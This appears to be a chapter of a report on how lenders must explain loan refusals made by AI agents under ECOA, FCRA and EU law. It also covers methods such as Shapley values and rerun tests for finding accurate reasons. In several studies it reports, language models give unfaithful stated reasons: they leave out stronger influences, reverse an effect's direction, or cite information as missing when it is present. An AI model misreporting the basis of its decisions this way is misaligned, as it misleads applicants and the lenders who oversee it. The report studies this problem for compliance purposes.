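When the invented lender's agent refuses the $20,000 loan, two federal statutes govern what the lender must tell the applicant. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives applicants a right to the specific reasons for a refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires further disclosures when a credit report or score contributed to the decision. Both apply to banks and other lenders, whether or not the agent counts as a model under SR 26-2 or any other guidance.

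### When a lender owes a notice

ECOA requires notice of "adverse action". Under Regulation B, this includes refusing credit in roughly the amount or on roughly the terms the applicant requested. It also includes closing an account, or worsening its terms without doing the same to most similar accounts. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2*, part of the official interpretation of Regulation B, excludes closing the account of someone currently in default.

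A lender can take adverse action without meaning to. If a consumer asks about a loan and the lender evaluates the consumer's information, decides to decline and says so, the inquiry becomes an application. According to the CFPB, this depends on how the lender responds, not on what the consumer asks. A customer-service agent that reads someone's account history and replies that they would not qualify has probably refused an application, in which case the lender owes a notice. The lender could avoid this by limiting the agent to explaining general lending criteria.

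The lender has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant, according to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. An application is complete when the lender has all the information it normally considers. The deadline applies even if the file is waiting for an officer's review or the bank has suspended its agent. If the lender makes a counteroffer, such as $10,000 instead of $20,000, and the applicant does not accept it, the lender has 90 days after making the offer to send the notice.

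If a pay slip is unreadable and the lender cannot decide without it, the lender may refuse the application as incomplete or write to ask for a better copy. But if the applicant also has two recent late payments, the invented policy already requires refusal. The lender can then refuse because of the late payments, but it cannot give the unreadable pay slip as the reason.

### What applicants receive

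A lender must notify a consumer of a refusal in writing. The notice must state the decision, the lender's name and address, the applicant's rights under ECOA, and the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance. It must also either give the specific reasons for the refusal or explain how to request them. The rules for business applicants depend on the business's revenue in the previous financial year.

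| Applicant | Notice of refusal | Access to the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer | In writing, within 30 days | In the notice, or on request within 60 days |
| Business with revenue of $1 million or less | Orally or in writing, within 30 days | As for a consumer, but the lender may explain the right to reasons when the business applies |
| Business with revenue above $1 million | Orally or in writing, within a reasonable time | In writing, if the business makes a written request within 60 days |

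The rules for smaller businesses also apply to new ones. A lender that received 150 or fewer applications in the previous calendar year may give its notices and reasons orally.

Waiting for a request saves the lender work, but it is risky with an agent. If the lender notified the invented applicant on December 10, 2026, the applicant could ask for the reasons until February 8, 2027, and the lender would then have 30 days to answer. By March 10, the vendor might have changed the language model. The lender should establish the reasons when it makes the decision, even if it does not send them yet.

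### Specific and principal reasons

Under Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender cannot say only that the applicant failed to meet its internal policies or to reach a qualifying score. "Our AI system did not approve your application" would fail for the same reason, since it does not identify anything about the applicant.

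The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

The regulation does not specify how many reasons a lender must give. According to the interpretation, giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant, but four is not a limit. If a refusal had five principal reasons, listing all five would be easier to defend than leaving one out to keep the list short.

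Both limits in the invented policy trigger an automatic refusal, and the interpretation requires a lender to disclose the specific factor behind such a refusal. For the invented applicant, the lender could write "debt payments in relation to income" and "late payments on credit obligations". It does not have to explain how or why either factor counted against the applicant, so it can omit the 43% ratio and the 40% limit.

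Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the regulation's text and the legislation's purposes both require stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of a model's decision. Faithfulness is therefore a legal requirement in lending as well as a desirable property.

A notice can accurately report the agent's reason even if that reason rests on a mistake. Suppose another applicant earns $5,200 a month and pays $1,976 towards debts, a ratio of 38%. The agent misreads the income as $4,700, calculates 42% and refuses the loan. The notice gives the reason as "debt payments in relation to income", which accurately describes what the agent considered, so it arguably meets the rule. But because the lender does not have to disclose the figures, the applicant may never learn that the agent misread the pay slip.

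### Whether an agent scores or judges

Regulation B divides methods of evaluating applicants into two categories. A credit scoring system evaluates applicants mechanically, using key attributes of the applicant and the transaction. To qualify as "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound", it must meet four criteria:

- Its developers based it on a comparison of creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period.
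- They built it to evaluate creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business purposes.
- They developed and validated it with accepted statistical methods.
- The lender periodically revalidates it and adjusts it if its predictions get worse.

Any system that does not meet all four is a judgmental system. A loan officer who reads a file and forms an opinion is the standard example.

An agent in the decider role appears to count as a judgmental system under this test. Its language model learned mainly from general text, not from a comparison of borrowers who repaid with borrowers who defaulted, and its developer did not build it to assess credit. The agent can also weigh a letter about a gap in employment, much as a loan officer would. Testing the agent on past loans would help it meet the third and fourth criteria but not the first two.

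An agent that refuses loans by itself is arguably a scoring system, because no person makes the decision. Under the interpretation, reasons in a judgmental system must relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision". The process also resembles scoring if the agent produces a probability of default and software refuses everyone above a cutoff. A bank could strengthen the case for scoring by training a downloadable model on some of its own past loans and validating it on others. The CFPB holds the lender responsible for validating a scoring system on its own data, so a vendor's test results would not be enough.

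The stronger reading is that a rented, general-purpose model is a judgmental system, because the regulation puts every system that fails the scoring criteria in that category. A qualifying scoring system may use age to predict default if it does not count old age against an applicant. A judgmental system may consider age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness, such as whether income will continue until the loan ends. An agent that sees a date of birth could easily go beyond this, so a lender would do well to remove the date from the file unless it is needed.

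The choice of category matters less for the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit. Even if the lender calls its agent judgmental, those reasons must be the principal ones and accurately describe what the system considered. On a literal reading, an agent "reviews" every word of the file, so a lender might claim that any unfavourable fact was a permissible reason, but that fact would still have to meet both requirements.

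Many workflows combine both methods, in which case the interpretation requires the reasons to come from the part of the system that the applicant failed. The table shows how this applies to the invented lender, assuming its agent counts as judgmental.

| How the refusal happened | Source of the reasons |
|---|---|
| An officer refused after reading the agent's summary | Factors the officer reviewed |
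| The agent extracted the figures and the scorecard refused | Factors the scorecard scored |
| The applicant passed the scorecard and the agent refused | Factors the agent considered, even if the scorecard also used them |
| The score fell in a middle band and the agent then refused | Both the scorecard and the agent |

If an officer approves the agent's refusal without opening the applicant's file, the lender cannot truthfully give the officer's view of the file as the reason for the decision.

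### Credit reports and scores

FCRA applies if the lender based its decision even partly on a consumer report, such as a credit bureau's record of late payments. The lender has to name the agency that supplied the report and explain that the agency did not make the decision. It also has to tell the applicant about the right to get a free copy of the report and to dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries was one of them.

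A lender that makes these disclosures must still give the reasons ECOA requires. According to the CFPB, a lender that refuses an applicant because of overdue debts has to say so, and cannot just say that it used a credit report. Listing the factors that lowered the applicant's credit score is not enough either, because the lender may have refused the loan for another reason, such as the debt-to-income ratio.

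A borrower refused after a review of rental history also has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). If a consumer reporting agency supplied it, the lender must identify that agency. If the language model agent found missed rent in bank statements that the applicant provided, FCRA's duties for outside information do not apply, but the missed rent may still be a principal reason for the refusal under ECOA.

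If a lender refuses consumer credit because of information from an outside source other than a consumer reporting agency, such as a web page its agent found, FCRA requires the lender to tell the applicant of the right to ask what kind of information it was. The lender therefore needs to know where each fact in the agent's file came from.

A lender may find it hard to tell whether a report the agent fetched affected the decision. The cautious approach is to make the FCRA disclosures whenever the agent received a report before refusing credit. Under ECOA, however, a lender cannot be cautious by listing every possible reason, because some would be false.

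### The CFPB's withdrawn circulars

For three years, lenders also had official guidance on how these duties applied to AI. In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) confirmed in Circular 2022-03 that lenders using complex algorithms still had to give specific and accurate reasons. As the law firm Cooley explained in *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), lenders may break the law by using a model so complex that they cannot say why they refused someone.

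Regulation B's sample notices include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit, such as "length of employment". Circular 2023-03, issued in September 2023, warned that lenders could not tick the nearest reason if it was not the real one. It also called for more detail when a decision used unfamiliar data. For example, if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where the customer shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

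The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). They were among 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group (NCLC, 2025). The agency said it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so would reduce compliance burdens. It also planned to reduce enforcement and saw no reason for companies to rely on the old documents. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but there is no clear sign that it has reissued either circular.

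Not everyone has noticed. In the May 2026 paper on Pramana, Kadaboina still presents Circular 2023-03 as a current requirement.

The withdrawal did not repeal the law that the circulars interpreted, and most of their content has a basis elsewhere.

| Point in the circulars | What remains |
|---|---|
| Complexity does not excuse a lender from giving reasons | ECOA has no exception for complex models, and the official interpretation covers all methods of credit evaluation |
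| Reasons must be accurate | The official interpretation requires them to describe the factors actually considered or scored |
| A lender cannot tick the closest reason on a sample form | Appendix C of Regulation B states the same rule |
| Unfamiliar data call for more detailed reasons | Only the general requirement that reasons be specific |

The 2026 amendments did not change the wording on methods, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The loss in the last row matters most, because an agent can draw on spending records, letters and much else that the sample forms do not mention, and lenders now have less guidance on how precisely to describe such factors.

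Other federal agencies and the states can still enforce these duties, and applicants can sue. Under ECOA, an individual can recover actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. NCLC explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, though a judge need not follow them.

A lender does not violate Regulation B's notice rules by making an unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical error if it had procedures reasonably designed to prevent such errors. It must correct the notice as soon as possible after discovering the mistake. An occasional software fault that prints the wrong reason could qualify as such an error. A lender that never tested whether its agent's reasons were true would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable, so validation records could help in court.

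### Changes in 2026

The CFPB's April rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), left the notice duties in § 1002.9 and their official interpretation unchanged. It removed the disparate-impact test and changed the rules on discouraging applicants and on special purpose credit programmes, which serve groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. Someone refused under such a programme still has a right to a notice. The October lawsuit that Rouzer describes challenges those three changes, so the notice duties should stay the same whoever wins.

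A separate 2026 rule covers the data that lenders collect on small-business applications. KPMG gives its compliance date as January 1, 2028. The rule does not replace a lender's duty to tell a business why it was refused credit.

Colorado will require more than federal law does. From January 1, 2027, banks there will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan, and give them a way to correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The applicant whose income the agent misread as $4,700 could then find the error, which the federal notice might not reveal.

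### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people request meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In the United States, ECOA's duty to explain a refusal applies whether a person or a machine made the decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union explained this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claimed some information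 was a trade secret, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or court, which would decide how much the customer could see.

The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. For the invented applicant, the lender could say that its rules would not have required refusal if monthly debt payments had been at least $156 lower and there had been no more than one recent late payment. Mentioning only the debt would be misleading, because the late payments alone were enough to require refusal. A US lender could name the same two factors in its notice without telling the applicant how much either would have to change.

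A credit decision can still fall under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions even if a loan officer is involved. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A court could treat an agent's recommendation similarly if officers almost always follow it.

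The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, where other EU law does not already provide one. Under a 2023 consumer credit directive, due to apply from November 20, 2026, consumers whose credit assessment is automated can request an explanation, express their own view and ask for a review by a person.

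## Producing accurate reasons for an agent's refusal

Lenders can find the principal reasons for a scorecard's refusals by subtraction, and they have a workable method for machine-learning credit models. Both methods need a fixed list of inputs and a numerical score. An agent that reads a whole loan file and writes "refuse" has neither, so a lender must find the agent's reasons another way or let something else make the decision.

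### Points lost on a scorecard

To explain a scorecard's refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each characteristic with a benchmark and names the largest shortfalls. The official interpretation of Regulation B does not prescribe a method, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that it gives two example benchmarks: the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the average for all applicants.

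Suppose another applicant passes both of the invented lender's fixed rules but scores 580, below a cutoff of 600.

| Characteristic | Applicant | Average near the cutoff | Points lost | Average of all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 100 | 128 | 28 | 121 | 21 |
| Late payments | 150 | 149 | −1 | 158 | 8 |
| Length of credit history | 170 | 178 | 8 | 196 | 26 |
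| Recent credit applications | 160 | 150 | −10 | 165 | 5 |
| Total | 580 | 605 | 25 | 640 | 60 |

The leading reason is card balances under the first benchmark and length of credit history under the second. A notice that gives two reasons would name both under either benchmark. The calculation is easy because the score is a sum, so the points for card balances don't depend on the applicant's credit history.

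### Dividing a machine-learning score

In a model built from decision trees, high card balances may matter much more for someone with a short credit history. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked in model risk at Wells Fargo, proposed a method for explaining refusals by such models. The method starts with an approved reference applicant and switches the characteristics, one at a time, to those of the refused applicant. It does this in every possible order, and the average effect of each characteristic is called its Baseline Shapley value.

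Suppose a model has only two inputs and measures risk in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default.

| Characteristics taken from the refused applicant | Log-odds of default |
|---|---|
| None | −3.0 (about a 5% chance) |
| Card balances only | −2.5 |
| Credit history only | −2.8 |
| Both | −1.0 (about a 27% chance) |

If card balances switch first, they add 0.5 and credit history then adds 1.5. If credit history switches first, it adds 0.2 and card balances then add 1.8. The averages are 1.15 for card balances and 0.85 for credit history, which add up to the gap of 2.0.

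The number of combinations doubles with each added input, from 4 for two inputs to 64 for six and over a million for 20. Nair and colleagues reduce the number by grouping related inputs into factors that a lender could name in a notice.

### The choice of comparison applicants

The reference applicant affects the answer here too. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. They generated five sets of 300,000 simulated credit records and trained a gradient-boosting model on each. In each set, they compared each of 400 refused applicants with 50 applicants who had only just passed. They first chose these 50 at random, then chose the 50 that the model's trees treated as most similar to the refused applicant.

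Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Errors in the model mattered much less. With the same comparison group, the trained model and the true default formula gave the same leading reason 93% of the time.

The table shows one applicant, who had a recent serious late payment and was using 53% of the available card limit. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

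| | Random comparison group | Similar comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of card limit used | 53% | 27% |
| Share with any account 30 or more days late | 54% | 100% |
| Contribution of late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of card borrowing | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total gap in log-odds | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, so late payments explained less of the gap and card borrowing explained more. Both calculations describe the model correctly. A lender should therefore choose its comparison group in advance and document the choice. Otherwise, it could pick whichever group gives the more convenient reason.

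The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file counted against the applicant in the first comparison. The simulated default formula treats newer files as less risky when card use is high. A notice that cited "length of credit history" would be accurate, but most people would take it to mean that their history was too short. Grouping causes a similar problem, because a contribution from "card borrowing" does not show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

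Sudjianto and Burakov mainly study a different measure, which is how much learning one characteristic changes the odds of default when the rest of the record is already known. If learning that characteristic raises the chance of default from 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. A refusal notice has to explain why the applicant scored worse than people who passed, so they do not offer this measure as a reason for refusal.

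### Factors that act together

Researchers have several mathematical tests of faithfulness. One checks whether the stated reasons would produce the decision by themselves. Another checks whether the decision changes when those reasons are removed. A third checks whether the weights in the explanation predict how the score moves when the inputs change. Shanklin and colleagues proved that any two of these tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

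They argue that the tests disagree because the exact meaning of an explanation is unspecified. "Card balances" on a notice could mean that lower balances would have led to approval, or that balances account for the largest share of the gap. The lender has to choose a meaning and justify it by the notice's form, purposes and governing rules.

Shanklin and colleagues applied this argument to the Wells Fargo procedure, for which the bank later sought a patent. They concluded that the reference applicant should be close to the standard for approval, since a notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. Nair and colleagues allow this, but in their illustration they used a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every characteristic. The argument gives no reason to prefer either of Sudjianto and Burakov's two groups, because both contain people who only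 just passed.

There is also no settled way to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high card balances add risk only when both are present.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor improved |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High card balances | 2 | 4 |

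A notice with two reasons would name late payments and recent applications, although correcting either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the credit bureau had misreported the card balances, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check them. Ranking factors by the last column would not always work, because when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, that column attributes none of the penalty to either. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule, and their analysis covers only refusals by a model and its cutoff, with no person involved.

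### Why these methods do not carry over to an agent

A letter about an employment gap has no standard value that a lender could copy from an approved applicant. Deleting the letter could also affect the decision, since the agent may then treat the gap as unexplained. If the lender changes the income on the application but not on the pay slip, the agent may refuse because the documents contradict each other.

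The agent also works in several steps, and one changed fact can alter all of them. Without the late payments, it might not retrieve the policy passage on late payments, so the new run would differ from the original in more than the fact being tested.

An agent that only approves or refuses also gives no score to divide among the facts, and its answer may vary between runs, so the lender would have to estimate a refusal rate for each combination of facts. Six facts have 64 combinations, and running each one 20 times would require 1,280 runs for a single reference applicant.

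If a lender fits a conventional model to the same loans and reports that model's reasons for the agent's refusal, those reasons could easily be false. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compared the Shapley values of language models that read loan data as a table with those of a gradient-boosting model. On average, the two kinds of model agreed on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction only 50% to 60% of the time, close to chance. AlMarri and colleagues found that the debt-to-income ratio affected Gemma 2 9B's predictions differently from those of the other models they tested.

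### Asking the agent

The easiest way to give reasons for a refusal is to use the explanation the agent writes itself. But that explanation doesn't prove why the agent refused, because written reasoning can leave out what actually produced the decision, as discussed in the section on records.

In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY measured how often this happens in a task that resembles lending. They gave language models 100 invented clients, each described by 18 facts, and asked the models to choose one of 13 financial advisers for each client and name the three facts that most influenced the choice. They then changed each fact three times, one fact at a time, and counted how often the recommendation changed. In a separate test, they kept one fact and hid the other 17.

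They tested eight Claude, GPT and Gemini configurations. In 58% of responses, a fact the model had not named affected the choice more than at least one of the three it had named. The comparison is strict because it sets the strongest of 15 unnamed facts against the weakest of three named ones, with only a few trials for each. But lenders face a similar standard, since they may not leave out a principal reason.

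The first reason a model named usually did influence its recommendation. Changing that fact altered the recommendation in 73% of trials on average, but changing the strongest fact the model didn't name altered it in 70%. More reasoning reduced such omissions somewhat. When Pawar and colleagues judged each fact's influence by keeping one fact at a time, GPT-5.4 left out a stronger fact in 76% of responses without reasoning and in 40% at its highest reasoning setting.

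Choosing reasons from a fixed list makes a model's answers more consistent. Pawar and colleagues repeated a question to a model that gave three reasons each time. When the model used its own words, 93% of the reasons changed, though many of these changes were only rewordings. When it chose from a fixed list, 24% changed. A lender could give its agent a list of standard reasons, but the agent would also need a way to describe other reasons, because the lender is not allowed to use the nearest match instead.

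Models can also misstate the direction of an effect. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* describes cases where a model reported that a financial characteristic had a positive effect when its measured effect was strongly negative. The study suggests that models rely on what the characteristic's name usually implies.

Some stated reasons are easy to check. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small open models to choose between candidate answers, each with a short profile, and to explain what a rejected candidate's profile lacked. In about a third of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing. If a lending agent refuses someone for "no proof of income", an officer can look for the pay slip.

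### Changing one fact and rerunning the file

A lender can also check a suspected reason for a single refusal with the test from the section on records, which changes one fact and reruns the file. If the agent refuses an applicant in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 6 of 20 after the lender fills a seven-month employment gap in the file, the gap probably contributed to the refusal.

The test also needs a control. Rastogi added the missing fact to the rejected candidate's profile and, in a separate run, added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. In a test with three models and four candidates, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. The difference was not statistically significant with three other models, or with six candidates. The study's clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the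 rejected candidate's profile than to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. A lender should therefore make an irrelevant change to the same document and check that the refusal rate stays about the same.

Testing 12 facts this way takes 280 runs, with 20 for each fact, 20 for one control and 20 for the unedited file. At an assumed 5 cents a run, that is $14 per refusal, which may be acceptable for a $20,000 loan. The law allows 30 days for the notice, which is enough time for the runs.

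As before, a positive result shows that the fact affects the chance of refusal on this file, not that it decided the original run.

### When two facts each suffice

Testing one change at a time fails completely for the invented applicant from earlier sections, who has a 43% debt ratio and two late payments. The table shows what the lender's policy requires.

| Debt ratio | Late payments | Result |
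|---|---|---|
| 43% | 2 | Refuse |
| 38% | 2 | Refuse |
| 43% | 0 | Refuse |
| 38% | 0 | Passes both rules |

When either of two facts is enough for the agent to refuse a loan, a test that changes one fact at a time finds neither reason, because the agent still refuses. Such refusals, which philosophers call overdetermined, are probably common in lending because people with high debts are also more likely to pay late.

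The lender can handle this case by starting with a file that clearly passes and adding only the high debt ratio, then starting again and adding only the late payments. The agent should refuse both times. This test misses facts that matter only in combination, but changing one fact at a time in the refused file works well for those, so a lender should run both tests.

Even used together, the two tests can miss the reasons for a refusal. Suppose an agent refuses anyone with at least two of three weaknesses, and an applicant has all three. Removing one weakness leaves two, so the agent still refuses. Keeping only one leads the agent to approve, so neither test identifies any of the three. Changing facts in pairs would reveal them, but 12 facts make 66 pairs, which require 1,320 runs at 20 runs each.

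Shapley values handle both examples correctly, assigning half the responsibility to each of the invented applicant's two facts and a third to each of the three weaknesses. But calculating them again requires many runs.

### Letting rules or a conventional model decide

The most dependable substitute is to have fixed rules or a credit model make the decision instead of the agent. Ordinary methods then find the reasons, and the agent at most words the notice. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) describes this as using the language model as a translator rather than an autonomous explainer. Tiwari's CredWise also keeps the scoring separate from the agent and uses Shapley values to explain the score to its human reviewer.

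For the invented applicant, code applies the two rules separately and reports that the applicant failed both. It can report every reason that was sufficient for refusal, as long as it checks every rule instead of stopping at the first failure. The reasons are accurate because they come from the calculation that made the decision.

A language model can misstate the reasons for a refusal even when it is given them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a conventional model to refuse applicants in an old German credit dataset. For each of 100 refusals, they gave five language models the three factors with the largest Shapley values and asked for an explanation the applicant could understand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 98% of cases about whether a factor had helped or hurt the applicant, compared with 93% for GPT-4.1 and only about 60%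 for GPT-4o mini.

In most of the errors, the language model gave a favourable factor as a reason for refusal. For example, a "critical" credit history counted in the applicant's favour in this dataset, but GPT-4o mini never described that correctly. A lender could probably prevent many of these errors by giving the language model only the factors that counted against the applicant.

The errors also affected women more than men. GPT-4o mini tended to present the applicant's bank account status as the most important factor even when it was not. It therefore identified the true leading factor for 90% of men but only 65% of women, whose leading factor was more often something else. Hiding an applicant's sex from the model would not fix this, because the model overstates the importance of account status for men and women alike.

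A lender can avoid all these errors by storing one approved sentence for each reason and using code to insert it. An agent adds little to a notice that only has to state "late payments on credit obligations".

The main drawback of this approach is that rules and scorecards cannot use some information. A lender can recover some of it by having the agent turn a letter into defined fields, such as the length of an employment gap and whether a document supports the explanation. The scorecard can then assign points to these fields. The lender needs enough past loans with such letters to set the points, and it will still lose details that nobody anticipated.

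### A true reason and useful advice

Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, examined what happens when an explanation gives a true reason but omits others. In one example, a family that has assets above $100,000 and owns a suitable home applies for public housing. Either fact bars admission. A language model correctly explains that the assets are too high but doesn't mention the home. If the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the agency will refuse it because of the home.

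Arunkumar calls an explanation recourse-valid if changing only the facts it names, and not what the person asked for, could reverse the decision. A single reason passes this test only if it shares a fact with every other sufficient reason. The invented applicant's two reasons have no facts in common, so a notice that names only the debt ratio is true but fails the test.

The study used seven sets of rules, four for access to software systems and three for US food aid, public housing and student aid. Code made the decisions, and 20 language models wrote 141,750 explanations of refusals. In six of the seven sets, for at least 95% of refusals with two or more reasons, no single reason would have been enough to help the person. Every possible case counts equally in these percentages, so they do not measure how often this happens to real applicants.

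Larger models did better when several reasons applied. The five leading commercial models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for open models with 8 billion to 21 billion parameters. The commercial models' average fell to 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

Checking whether the reasons were true did not reveal the failures. Among refusals with several reasons, a score for truth had an AUC of 0.49 at separating explanations that would help from those that would not, no better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna did only slightly better, at 0.62, when Arunkumar asked it whether the reasons were correct, but it reached 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. A weaker judge reached only 0.67 on that second question, so a lender should test an AI judge on cases with known answers before using it to check notices.

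Asking models for every rule that caused the refusal raised the share of recourse-valid explanations by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had room to improve. Giving three small models the full list of reasons, calculated by code, raised their average to 95%. Asking models what the applicant should change made almost no difference, and the specific advice from those three small models worked only 17% to 21% of the time.

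US law requires a lender to give its reasons for a refusal, but not to advise the applicant on how to get approved. For the invented applicant, naming both the debt ratio and the late payments satisfies the law and is also recourse-valid. But the applicant cannot erase a late payment and may have to wait until it is more than a year old. Even after passing both rules, the application would go to the scorecard and could still fail there. A lender that wants to give advice should first make the proposed changes to the application in its own system and run every rule and the scorecard on the result.

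A lender's reasons for refusing a loan can differ from advice on how to get one. The lender has to state a principal reason even if the applicant can do nothing about it. Suggesting a smaller loan may be useful advice, but it does not explain why the lender refused the larger one.

### Whether lenders can meet the duty now

The answer depends on what makes the decision.

| Role | Where the reasons come from | Can the lender meet the duty now? |
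|---|---|---|
| Assistant | The officer's own record of the decision | Yes, if the officer decides from the file |
| Extractor | Failed rules and points lost on the scorecard | Yes, with established methods |
| Decider, refusing under fixed rules | Code that applies the same rules | Yes, if the code's result is binding |
| Decider, refusing by judgment | The agent's explanation and reruns of the file | Not reliably |

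When an agent assists a loan officer, the officer should record the reasons for a refusal before seeing any draft of the notice. Otherwise the officer may accept the agent's wording, and the notice could give reasons the officer never considered.

With an extractor, the reasons will match the decision, but the decision may rest on a misread figure. Before sending the notice, staff should compare the figures behind each principal reason with the applicant's documents. For most refusals this means checking only a few numbers.

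In the decider role, if code applies the fixed rules first, the reasons for refusals under those rules are as reliable as those from any conventional system. Accurate reasons are harder to produce when an application passes every rule and the agent then refuses it because of something it read.

A court might well accept an agent's account of a refusal as it would a loan officer's. Defenders of such agents could argue that the law has always accepted officers' accounts without requiring experiments, even though officers may also be mistaken about their reasons. But a lender can test an agent far more thoroughly than an officer, and if its tests show that the agent often leaves out important reasons, the lender will struggle to defend its refusal notices as accurate.

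A lender that still wants the agent to refuse applicants by judgment should run both kinds of test on every such refusal, state only the reasons the tests support, and send the file to an officer if the tests support none. This would catch many false reasons, but it would miss the influence of anything nobody thought to test, such as an applicant's college or wording.

For now, it is safer to let the agent approve loans on the terms requested, which requires no notice of refusal, and to have an officer decide the other applications from the documents. The officer then has to decide independently instead of signing the agent's refusal.
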